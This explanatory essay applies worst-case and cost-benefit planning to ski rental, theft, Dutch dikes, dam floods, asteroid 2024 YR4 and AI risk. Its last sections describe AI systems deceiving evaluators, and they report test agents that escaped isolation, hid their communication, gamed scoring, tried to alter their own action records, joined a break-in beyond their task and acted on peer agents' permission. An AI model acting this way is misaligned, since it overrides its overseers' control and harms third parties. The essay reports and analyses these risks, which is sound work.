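Without a forecast, the skier should rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This costs at most 199, when the best plan costs 100, so it never costs more than twice as much as the best plan. Buying on any other day is worse relative to the best plan if the season ends right after the purchase. A skier who buys on day 50 pays 149, almost three times the best cost of 50.

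A skier who trusts the forecast completely buys on the first day if it predicts at least 100 days, and otherwise always rents. This is ideal if the forecast is right. But if it predicts a short season and the season lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays ten times the lowest possible cost, and this ratio can grow without limit in longer seasons.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least 100 days of skiing, the skier buys skis at the start of day 100λ, and otherwise at the start of day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 in the first case and day 200 in the second.

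| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | Under 100 days | The rent | The same | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The cost is therefore at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right and 3 times if it is wrong. Judged by these limits, the rule is better than the no-forecast rule, whose limit is 2, if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time. In general, the limits are 1 + λ if the forecast is right and 1 + 1/λ if it is wrong.

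Choosing the buying day at random gives better guarantees. With λ = 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' random rule costs on average at most 1.27 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right and 2.61 times if it is wrong. These guarantees assume that the length of the season doesn't depend on which day the skier draws.

In their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that no rule with a fixed buying day can improve on both limits at once as the price grows. They also stress that the skier has to choose λ before knowing how wrong the forecast is.

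*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) improves on the rule above for particular forecasts. If the forecast is under 100 days and correct, the skier will never reach day 100, so planning to buy on day 100 instead of day 200 adds no cost, and it lowers the limit for a wrong forecast from 3 to 2. For a forecast of 120 days, the paper's rule is to buy on day 121, with a limit of 1.2 if the forecast is correct and 2.2 if it is wrong. But if the season lasts one day longer than forecast, the skier pays 220, whereas buying on day 50 would have cost 149. Zhao and colleagues warn that a rule can have good limits for perfect and terrible forecasts and still do badly when the forecast is slightly wrong.

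Many forecasts are probabilities rather than single numbers. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) gives fixed and random buying rules for such forecasts. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) compare the skier with someone who knows the true odds rather than with the best cost in hindsight. The premium uses the same comparison.

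Cui and Dinitz's skier finds the best buying day for the forecast and then waits another √b days, where b is the price of skis. If skis cost 100, the wait is 10 days. The delay protects the skier against seasons that run a little longer than forecast and end just after the purchase. If the forecast is off by a day on average, at most one season in ten can run more than 10 days over, so needless purchases cost at most about 10 on average. The skier also buys early if the forecast gives a very long season little chance. The extra cost is of order √b if the forecast is right and b log b if it is badly wrong. Cui and Dinitz prove that any rule as good as theirs with a perfect forecast must risk an extra cost of at least order b log b with a bad one.

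### When learning comes too late

These guarantees are of little use for one-off decisions. For two options, the Tsallis-INF limit against an opponent is 4√(2T) + 1 after T rounds, where the loss in each round is at most 1. With fewer than 34 rounds, the limit is higher than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. A planner who makes one decision a year would need 34 years before the limit fell below the largest possible loss.

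Sometimes a planner can run trials before committing to one option. In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) show that trying the options equally often, in random order, gives the best possible error rate against an opponent. They also show that a planner who insists on that protection gives up the best error rate on some problems where chance determines the outcomes. For a single decision with no trials and an unreliable forecast, Kurtz and van Parys's rule is a closer fit, because it doesn't need later rounds.

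Irreversible losses are a separate problem. The bandit guarantees assume that the loss in any round is at most 1. If most losses are about 1 but a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, the planner has to rescale the losses, and every guaranteed limit becomes 10,000 times larger. The rules also learn by trying options that look bad, which is reckless if one try could be fatal.

Slow feedback delays both learning and defence. If a saboteur's damage takes 60 days to show, he can keep doing damage for 60 days before the planner has any reason to react. Waiting for better information, as planners may do with an asteroid, is useful only if the information arrives while they can still act on it.

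### The patient opponent

An opponent may also behave well until the planner relaxes. Suppose guarding a warehouse costs 1 a night, and a thief who finds it unguarded takes goods worth 20. Nobody notices the losses until a guard catches him. The owner posts a guard every night for 100 nights. If nothing happens, the owner then guards only on randomly chosen nights, and returns to guarding every night if a guard catches a thief.

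A patient thief stays away for 100 nights and then steals every night until a check catches him. If each night has a 5% chance of a check, he succeeds 19 times on average and takes 380 in total. Guarding those nights would have cost 19, so the exposure is 361. If there is no thief, spot checks save 252, which is 95% of the cost of guarding the other 265 nights of the year. That saving is the premium for guarding every night, which is the better plan if the probability of a patient thief is above 252/(252 + 361), or 41%.

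| Nights checked | Average number of thefts | Thief takes | Owner saves in a year if there is no thief | Break-even probability of a thief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 92 | 1,842 | 262 | 13% |
| 5% | 19 | 380 | 252 | 41% |
| 20% | 4 | 80 | 212 | 74% |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 133 | 87% |

Checking on 20% of nights instead of 1% costs the owner 50 a year and reduces the thief's gain by more than 1,700. An owner who thinks there is a 10% chance of a thief does best by checking on about 9% of nights.

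A patient thief gains the same amount however long the quiet period lasts. If the owner guards for 200 nights before relaxing, the thief still takes 380, and an owner with no thief spends 95 more.

The same example shows why the cost of protection against an opponent grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. If the owner checks on a share p of the remaining 265 nights, the checks cost 265p, and the thief takes at most 20/p. These amounts are equal, at about 73 each, when p is 27%. With four times as many nights, they would be equal at half that share, and each would double.

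The thief can also come back. If the owner relaxes again after every 100 quiet nights, the thief can do this about 30 times in ten years and take roughly 11,500, more than three times the cost of guarding every night. If the owner doubles the quiet period after each catch, the thief gets about five chances and takes 1,900. Doubling adds no cost if there is no thief, because the owner never catches anyone.

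All these figures assume that the thief can't tell which nights have a guard. If he can, he steals only on unguarded nights, takes about 5,000 in the first year, and never triggers a return to full protection. Spot checks also do little to stop a thief who can empty the warehouse of goods worth 5,000 in a single visit. With checks on 5% of nights, he will succeed 95% of the time, and the owner will learn about him only afterwards.

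## Choosing protection against floods and asteroids

A thief can wait for the guard to leave, but the timing of a flood or asteroid strike doesn't depend on how well people are protected. For both hazards, the answer to all four questions for spotting an opponent is "no", so the planner can weigh the cost of protection directly against the expected loss. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the odds of a rare disaster very well.

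### Van Dantzig's dike

On 1 February 1953 the North Sea broke the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands in 67 places, and more than 1,800 people died. The government set up a commission, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the new dikes should be. Until a few decades before the flood, Dutch engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, a worst-case rule based on a short list of floods. The 1953 flood was far higher than any before it.

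A stricter worst-case rule was impossible because the records of high tides suggested no practical upper limit. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had found that the yearly probability of a tide above a given height falls exponentially with height. At Hook of Holland the probability halved about every 21 cm, or every 25 cm in a later analysis of the type of storm that causes the highest floods. Every dike therefore has some chance of failing, and the planner has to decide how small to make that chance.

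Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, minimises the cost of building plus the expected cost of all future floods. Let p₀ be the yearly probability of a flood with the present dike, X the number of metres added, and α the rate at which the probability falls with height. If a flood destroys property worth V, the expected loss each year is p₀Ve^(−αX). At a discount rate δ, a constant yearly loss that continues forever is worth the yearly amount divided by δ today. If building costs a fixed sum I₀ plus k per metre, the total is

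I₀ + kX + (p₀V/δ)e^(−αX)

An extra metre is worth adding until its cost equals the flood loss it prevents. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k = α(p₀V/δ)e^(−αX)

and so the best increase in height is

X = (1/α) ln(αp₀V/(δk))

The fixed cost I₀ doesn't affect the best height, although it does affect whether raising the dike is worthwhile at all.

Suppose a dike has a 1% chance of failing each year, a flood would do 20 billion euros of damage, and each added metre costs 100 million euros and divides the flood probability by e³, or about 20. The probability then halves every 23 cm, which is close to the Dutch figures. If we ignore the fixed cost and use a 4% discount rate, the expected loss without raising the dike is 200 million euros a year, which is worth 5 billion today. The increase that minimizes total cost is (1/3) ln 150 = 1.67 m. It costs 167 million to build and leaves an expected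 flood loss of 33 million, for a total of about 200 million. A cautious planner who adds 4 m spends 400 million and has almost no expected flood loss left, so the premium for caution is about 200 million.

### When the flood model is wrong

The premium is correct only if the planner's flood probability is right. The table shows the costs, in millions of euros, if floods are ten times as likely as the planner believes.

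| Increase in height | Building cost | Total if the model is right | Total if floods are ten times likelier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.67 m | 167 | 200 | 500 |
| 2.44 m | 244 | 247 | 277 |
| 4 m | 400 | 400 | 400 |

With this error, the 4 m plan is 100 million cheaper than the plan that looked best. Caution saves money here even though nobody is choosing floods to hurt the town. The 4 m plan is cheaper than the 1.67 m plan whenever floods are more than seven times as likely as believed.

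This supports some caution, but not a 4 m increase. Raising the dike by 4 m is better on average than raising it by 1.67 m only if the chance that floods are ten times likelier than estimated is above about two-thirds. An increase of 2.44 m, which is best if floods are ten times likelier, beats 1.67 m once that chance is above 17%. The expected loss is proportional to the flood probability, so the planner can use the average of the possible probabilities in the formula. With a 20% chance of a tenfold error, the average is 2.8 times the original estimate and the best increase is 2.01 m.

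Building too low is much worse than building too high. A dike one metre below the best height costs about 536 million more in total, because the remaining flood loss is 20 times as large, while a dike one metre too high costs only 68 million more. Uncertainty about how fast the flood probability falls with height is another reason to build higher. If each metre divides the probability by e² instead of e³, the 1.67 m plan costs 344 million in total, compared with 280 million for the best plan, 2.30 m.

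Van Dantzig also knew most of his constants only roughly. He treated the choice as a minimax problem over the constants, taking the highest reasonable flood probability, property value and rate of sinking, and the lowest reasonable building cost and discount rate. This gave a dike of 6.73 m, compared with the height at the time of 4.25 m. He then called the combination "rather pessimistic", because it assumed every estimate was wrong in the same direction, and judged that about 6 m was safe enough. The extra 0.73 m would have cost at least 31 million guilders, to protect property he valued at up to 10 billion.

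Van Dantzig also doubled the property value to allow for deaths and the disruption a flood causes. This implies roughly a million guilders for each life lost in 1953. (The paper prints 100,000, but dividing its loss figure of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders by 1,800 deaths gives about a million.) He thought this far too high to serve as a general norm, yet with his constants the doubling adds only about 27 cm to the dike. The logarithm in the formula makes the best height insensitive to such judgements, which is useful when people can't agree on them.

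### Dikes that sink while the country gets richer

The simple formula assumes nothing changes over time. But the property behind a dike usually becomes more valuable, and van Dantzig estimated that the dikes were sinking relative to the sea by about 0.7 m a century. Suppose the property in the example grows in value by 2% a year and the dike sinks at this rate. The expected loss then grows by about 4.1% a year, faster than the 4% discount rate, so the discounted total over all future years is infinite. Raising the dike once is not enough, whatever the height, and it has to be raised repeatedly.

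Van Dantzig's solution restores the lost height at regular intervals, which returns the flood probability to the same level each time. CPB's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), from the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, explains that this is wrong in a growing economy because the expected yearly loss is what should stay within fixed limits. If the damage from a flood doubles, the flood probability has to halve.

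The one-off formula already points in this direction. At the best height, the remaining yearly flood probability is

δk/(αV)

which is 1 in 15,000 in the example. It falls as V rises, and it doesn't depend on the original probability p₀. If the sea rises, or floods turn out to be ten times likelier than expected, the town needs a higher dike to reach 1 in 15,000, but 1 in 15,000 is still the right target. So a government can set a probability standard, test the dikes against it periodically, and raise those that fail.

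Testing also reduces the damage from a bad flood model. If the town builds 1.67 m, learns after ten years that floods are ten times more likely than it assumed, and then adds another 0.77 m, the total cost is about 350 million euros in today's money. That is 50 million less than building 4 m at the start, if the second round of work has a small fixed cost. Records of ordinary high water can reveal the error before a flood happens.

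### The Dutch standards

In 1993 and 1995, very high water on the Rhine and Meuse nearly overtopped Dutch levees, and in 1995 the authorities evacuated more than 250,000 people. The rivers reached extreme levels more often than engineers had thought, and the government began works estimated at 2.2 billion euros. While analysing this project, the economist Carel Eijgenraam found the error in van Dantzig's solution.

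In 2008, a second state committee recommended that the Netherlands make its legal flood standards ten times as strict everywhere, mainly because the population had almost doubled since 1953 and the economy had grown fivefold. The plan would have cost an estimated 11.5 billion euros. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam and colleagues, 2014) describes the cost-benefit study that led the government to a cheaper plan.

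Their model chooses when, where and by how much to raise the dikes over at least 300 years. It covers all 53 large areas protected by a ring of dikes or high ground, and it minimises building costs plus expected flood losses. Each round of work has a fixed cost, so the best plan is to raise a dike by a large amount, let the expected loss rise as the economy grows, and then raise the dike again. The researchers valued each death at about 6 million euros, based on a survey of people living behind the dikes. The equivalent figure for road safety was 2.5 million.

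They found that only three regions needed stricter standards: parts of the Rhine and Meuse area, the southern part of the Flevoland polder, and some areas near Rotterdam. The work there would cost about 3.7 billion euros, 7.8 billion less than the committee's plan. For one area near Rotterdam, they recommended tightening the standard from 1 flood in 4,000 years to 1 in 10,000.

Part of the saving came from finding out where floods do the most damage. Damage depends on how deep the water gets, and it gets deepest along the rivers, but the existing standards were strictest along the coast, where the land is lowest. The efficient standards were therefore roughly the reverse of the legal ones, and with a uniform tenfold increase, much of the money would have gone to the wrong places.

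The 7.8 billion euros in avoided building costs is the researchers' own estimate, and the country gives up some protection in return. They put the first-year return on the investments they rejected at about 1%, so spending the 7.8 billion would have reduced expected damage by about 80 million euros a year. Every investment they accepted returned at least 5.5%. The rejected projects may become worthwhile later, because expected flood damage under unchanged standards doubles between 2017 and 2050 in their base case. If it kept growing at that rate, a return of 1% would reach 5.5% after about 80 years.

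The results are uncertain, but not uncertain enough to justify the committee's plan. The researchers drew 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs. Where the best estimate of the efficient standard was 1 in 2,000, the 80% range could run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The committee's plan would have raised a dike's legal standard from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. The ranking of areas barely changed across the combinations, so the advice on where to spend first is more reliable than any single standard.

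In 2012 the responsible minister accepted that a tenfold increase everywhere was unnecessary, and the chairman of the committee that had proposed it agreed. The government planned to write the new standards into law by 2017.

### Dams and the probable maximum flood

American dam builders have taken the opposite approach, which is in principle a pure worst-case rule. They design high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill people, for the probable maximum flood. They derive this flood mainly from the probable maximum precipitation, officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible at a place for a given duration and storm area.

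The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) finds no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit, and storms have exceeded past estimates of the supposed maximum. Engineers make these estimates by taking the largest recorded storms, deciding where else each one could have occurred, and scaling up its rainfall to allow for moister air. The record is patchy. One of the most important measurements, 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942, was made with a mason jar. The official maximum for much of the eastern United States depends heavily on how far from Smethport engineers think that storm could have happened.

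The "maximum" therefore depends on which storms are on the list, much as the cold-store owner's worst case depended on which outages were listed. It also has a probability, which the definition leaves out. The review gives a rough range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million for the yearly chance of exceeding current estimates. If each of the country's more than 16,000 high-hazard dams had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing catastrophically each year, about two would fail per year on average. At 1 in 10 million, one would fail about every 600 years.

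The dike formula shows roughly how much this range matters. Suppose an extra metre on a dam costs 5 million euros and the other figures are the same as for the dike. A yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is then right for a dam whose failure would do 670 million euros of damage, and 1 in 10 million is right for one whose failure would do 670 billion. Of two dams built to the same "maximum", one could have too little protection and the other far too much, and the engineers could not tell which was which.

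Worst-case design has still worked fairly well for dams. The National Academies call it a successful engineering standard because floods beyond the design level have seldom caused failures. Worst-case design also spares engineers from estimating probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or less from records covering 10 to 100 years. Planners who completely distrust such estimates could use minimax regret or another decision rule that doesn't require probabilities, but they would still have to list the possible storms.

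The review recommends redefining the probable maximum as a depth of rain with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded, for a stated climate period. It also recommends estimating that depth with climate models detailed enough to simulate individual storms, which should be possible within a decade, according to the review. Federal and state agencies would choose the probability, since the acceptable risk from a dam is a question for society. The new estimates may be least reliable for the half of high-hazard dams with catchments smaller than 20 km², where extreme rain is hardest to model, according to the review. A section of US law, *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*, calls for a plan to update the national figures within six years of the review and at least every ten years after that.

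### Thresholds for asteroids

A dike planner can refine the estimated odds of a flood but will never know the date of the next one in advance. An asteroid's path is already largely settled, and its impact probability mostly reflects how well astronomers know the orbit. More observations will usually move that probability towards 0 or 100% years before the possible impact, so an asteroid planner can wait for them instead of choosing now between protection and doing nothing.

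Two international bodies set up under United Nations auspices handle the early stages. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of space agencies, plans missions to study or deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out when each kind of work should start.

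| Action | Impact probability above | Size above | Impact within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public warning | 1% | 10 m | Any time |
| Preparation on the ground | 10% | 20 m | 20 years |
| Planning of space missions | 1% | 50 m | 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% level for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. It set the 20 m limit for ground preparation after an object about 18 m across exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 with surprisingly large effects. Mission planning starts at a lower probability than ground preparation because a mission needs years of lead time, while emergency planners first need to know roughly where the asteroid would land.

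If astronomers' probabilities are accurate, at most one in ten alerts that start at a 1% impact probability should reach 10%, the level that leads to preparations on the ground. Of 1,000 asteroids with a 1% impact probability, ten should hit. If more than 100 of them later reached 10%, more than ten would be expected to hit, which contradicts the first estimate.

### 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the probability then rose for 52 days. It passed 1% in late January, and *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (SMPAG, 2025) records a warning from the International Asteroid Warning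 Network (IAWN) on 29 January. The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two days later. Further observations soon brought it close to zero.

The impact probability usually rises like this before a near miss, so the rise didn't mean that the asteroid was on course to hit Earth. Astronomers calculate the region of space that the asteroid could pass through, and the impact probability is roughly the share of that region that Earth takes up. Better measurements shrink the region, so Earth's share grows as long as Earth stays inside it. Once Earth falls outside, the probability drops to almost nothing.

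The asteroid's estimated size, 40 to 90 m, met the threshold for mission planning. On 31 January, with the impact probability at 1.3%, SMPAG decided that it was too early for immediate action. On 5 February, at 1.6%, it judged specific recommendations for missions "premature". Unless the threat grew sooner, it would decide when the asteroid was about to fade from view, around the end of April, but by then no decision was needed.

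The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon stood at 4.3% by June 2025, and researchers thought an impact could endanger satellites and astronauts on the lunar surface, according to *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026). *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (ESA, 2026) says that most people expected no further view of the asteroid until 2028. But astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see it, and the images showed that it would miss the Moon by about 22,900 km. The latest analysis, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), puts its diameter at about 61 m and rules out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

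### What waiting saved and what it risked

Waiting saved the cost of a mission to an asteroid that was going to miss, but it required observing time. By May 2025, at least 63 observatories had contributed more than 500 observations. Waiting until the end of April also carried little risk, since it used about three months of the nearly eight years before the possible impact.

A longer delay would have been riskier. Suppose the impact probability had still been 3% when the asteroid faded from view. The next good view would probably have come in 2028, leaving less than five years to design, build and launch a mission and for its push to move the asteroid off course. The figures below are invented, in millions of euros. An impact would cost 10,000, and a deflection mission costs 500, including 50 for design. A mission succeeds 80% of the time if design starts in 2025, and 50% of the time if all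 work starts in 2028.

| Choice in 2025 | Cost if the asteroid would miss | Average cost if it would hit | Average cost at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build the mission now | 500 | 2,500 | 560 |
| Design it now, decide on building in 2028 | 50 | 2,500 | 124 |
| Wait until 2028 | 0 | 5,500 | 165 |
| Never act | 0 | 10,000 | 300 |

A planner who compares only the worst-case outcomes would rate building now and designing now equally, though building costs 436 million more on average. Waiting until 2028 is cheaper than building now if the impact probability is below 14%. But the design work is cheap and preserves the better chance of success, so it is better than waiting once the probability exceeds 1.6%. That threshold is close to the published 1% threshold for planning missions, although the match depends on the invented figures. If an impact would cost 100,000 million, the design work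 would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%.

Waiting also rules out slower methods. *TTX5 reference sheet*, a handout for an asteroid exercise, describes a spacecraft that would push an asteroid with its ion engines for months or years. It also lists a nuclear explosion near the asteroid, a method that treaties restrict and nobody has tried for deflection.

The harmless ending doesn't prove that the thresholds are right. Only two asteroids have reached this level of concern in the past 25 years, 2024 YR4 and Apophis, whose estimated impact probability peaked at 2.7% in 2004. With odds like these, both would miss about 94% of the time, even if the thresholds were badly chosen. Borzych expects more such cases, because two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as today's telescopes. A planner who launched a mission at every non-zero probability would then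 waste far more money than today, while a threshold that triggers only design work would still be affordable.

A spacecraft that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could in principle be misused to push another one toward Earth.

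## Deciding when to plan for an adversary in AI

A spacecraft that can deflect asteroids could do harm by failing, which planners can treat as chance, or by falling into the wrong hands, which they can treat as the act of an opponent. An AI system could also do harm by pursuing a goal against its instructions, and researchers disagree about whether to plan for that as chance or as an opponent's act.

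### Faults, misuse and disobedient agents

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, separates accidents, people who use AI to cause harm, and AI systems that cause harm intentionally. The four questions for spotting a threat that responds to the defence give these answers:

| Source of harm | Observes the defence | Gains from the harm | Can shift | Probability changes with protection |
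| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental fault | No | No | No | Only where testing removes the fault |
| Person misusing AI | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent acting against instructions | Sometimes | Not in the best-documented case | Yes | Yes |

An AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, such as running code, might accidentally wipe a company's code. Jackson expects such accidents to become routine, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail however good their safety devices are. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, add that malfunctions would continue even if developers solved misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

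Testing makes faults rarer, and the remaining faults don't shift towards untested cases. A planner can therefore weigh the cost of testing against the expected loss, as they would for flood protection. But if thousands of companies use the same model, one fault can hit all of them on the same day, so the planner can't assume that errors will average out across companies.

People who misuse AI adapt, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, notes that adversaries typically develop new attacks once a defence works.

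Misuse is also hard to recognise from a single request. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that a model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or for fraud. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and web browsers. A fraudster who switches to another AI model still has to get past the same email filter.

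### A process that is not hostile and a product that may be

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, set out the reasons for assuming the worst about the third source of harm in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He thinks researchers often confuse these reasons, and says he did so himself until shortly before writing.

One reason to plan for an adversary is that something may be searching for the plan's weak points. If ten clever people check the plans of an AI system that wants something they don't, Shlegeris expects the system to find a harmful action that they miss. The system isn't choosing at random, so it doesn't help that most possible actions are harmless. Suppose there are 100 ways around a set of safeguards and the developer closes 90. A fault that follows one of the 100 at random now gets through a tenth as often, but a system that can find any open route still gets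 through every time.

Another reason to plan for the worst case is that most of the possible outcomes may be bad, even if nobody is choosing among them. Developers train a model by adjusting it automatically, step by step, until it performs well. This process isn't designed to produce a hostile system. If half the systems it might produce are safe, Shlegeris says, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk at this stage therefore depends on how common hostile systems are, rather than on whether one could exist.

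Training may or may not produce an opponent, but if it does, the opponent chooses what happens next. In the break-even formula, the probability of an opponent depends on the training process, and the exposure depends on the system's ability to find weak points. Someone can accept Shlegeris's worst-case reasoning about the exposure and still think an opponent is unlikely.

Shlegeris's other reasons for assuming the worst case don't depend on it being likely. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. According to a reply to Shlegeris's essay, the worst case is also often much easier to reason about than a realistic one. In research, the assumption does almost no harm because no user is refused anything, although it can make a solvable problem look impossible.

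Shlegeris also argues that if humanity's chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as safety research progresses, a little more progress helps most when the chance is 50%. At 1% or 99%, it helps about 1/25 as much. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely therefore have reason to work on scenarios worse than the one they expect. This is a reason for choosing a research topic, but it doesn't show that the worse scenario is likely.

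More recent work gives the worst-case view some support. Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, argue that society is highly likely to face a threat of losing control of AI eventually, because companies and governments will keep giving more capable systems more access. They recommend giving each system only the access its task needs, but don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined agents inside several AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission.

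### Narayanan and Kapoor on speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research could settle the question. For example, asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared to have some chance of impact because measurements were imprecise, and further observations eliminated that chance. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now would settle whether the war will happen. They classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk.

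They also doubt that a badly misaligned system would get far, because organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable on minor ones, and a system that took commands too literally would fail early. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and put several layers of defence around it.

Some people reject cost-benefit calculations that rely on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players can calculate exact odds, but forecasters of AI catastrophe can do neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith combined rough personal probabilities for six premises into an estimate of about 5% by 2070. In May 2022, about a year after first publishing the estimate, he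 raised it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit damage whatever its cause, instead of estimating probabilities. Many of these are "no regret" policies, which help whichever view of AI is right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and better tools for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, because it depends on a single barrier and concentrates power in a few companies.

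*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, describes government measures as extraordinary if they act before harm occurs, restrict people who didn't cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The two also argue that freely downloadable AI models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions may provide only months of delay.

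Thompson argued that AI is different because its dangers can surprise even its developers. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about jobs in 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI will change human life more than any earlier technology.

The asteroid example also supports action more than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Space agencies start planning missions when the probability of impact reaches 1%, even though the uncertainty is only about measurement, because missions take years to prepare.

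A second difficulty is that a hostile AI system, unlike an asteroid, could hide the danger it poses. Shlegeris expects such a system to wait until its developers connect it to the internet before acting, so it would do as well in tests as a safe one. Examining its internals might reveal the difference, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that whether this works depends on how the system is designed and how much developers invest in the techniques.

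They also accept that resilience is not always a safe hedge. Spreading powerful AI widely helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but makes a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend spreading it cautiously and being ready to change course. As with floods and sabotage at the ten depots, protecting against one danger may not protect against the other, and in AI it may even make the other worse.

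### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult cybersecurity problems escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calling the episode a "warning shot".

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

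In some ways the agents behaved like an opponent. Within days of OpenAI rebuilding the system they had used to communicate, they found another way to communicate. They studied how the test would score them and looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Some joined the attack even though they had noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

In other ways the agents didn't act like adversaries. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents gained nothing from Hugging Face's losses, so the zero-sum argument for worst-case planning doesn't fully apply. They also misunderstood the scoring, and most kept attacking for no benefit when they already had the answers they needed. Some agents refused to take part, and some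 tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The conditions that set off the attack were fairly specific. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. It later found that running such tests with the instructions and controls it uses for customers could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misbehaviour as an engineering problem. But the incident weakens their argument that systems must earn trust before they can do serious harm, because these agents did the damage during testing.

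The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent sent it permission. Because such failures can be linked, a planner who expects a few agents in 1,000 to misbehave may see hundreds do so at once.

CyberScoop (2026) reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. OpenAI's security alerts flagged suspicious activity only on 19 July, after the agents had spent several days inside Hugging Face's systems.

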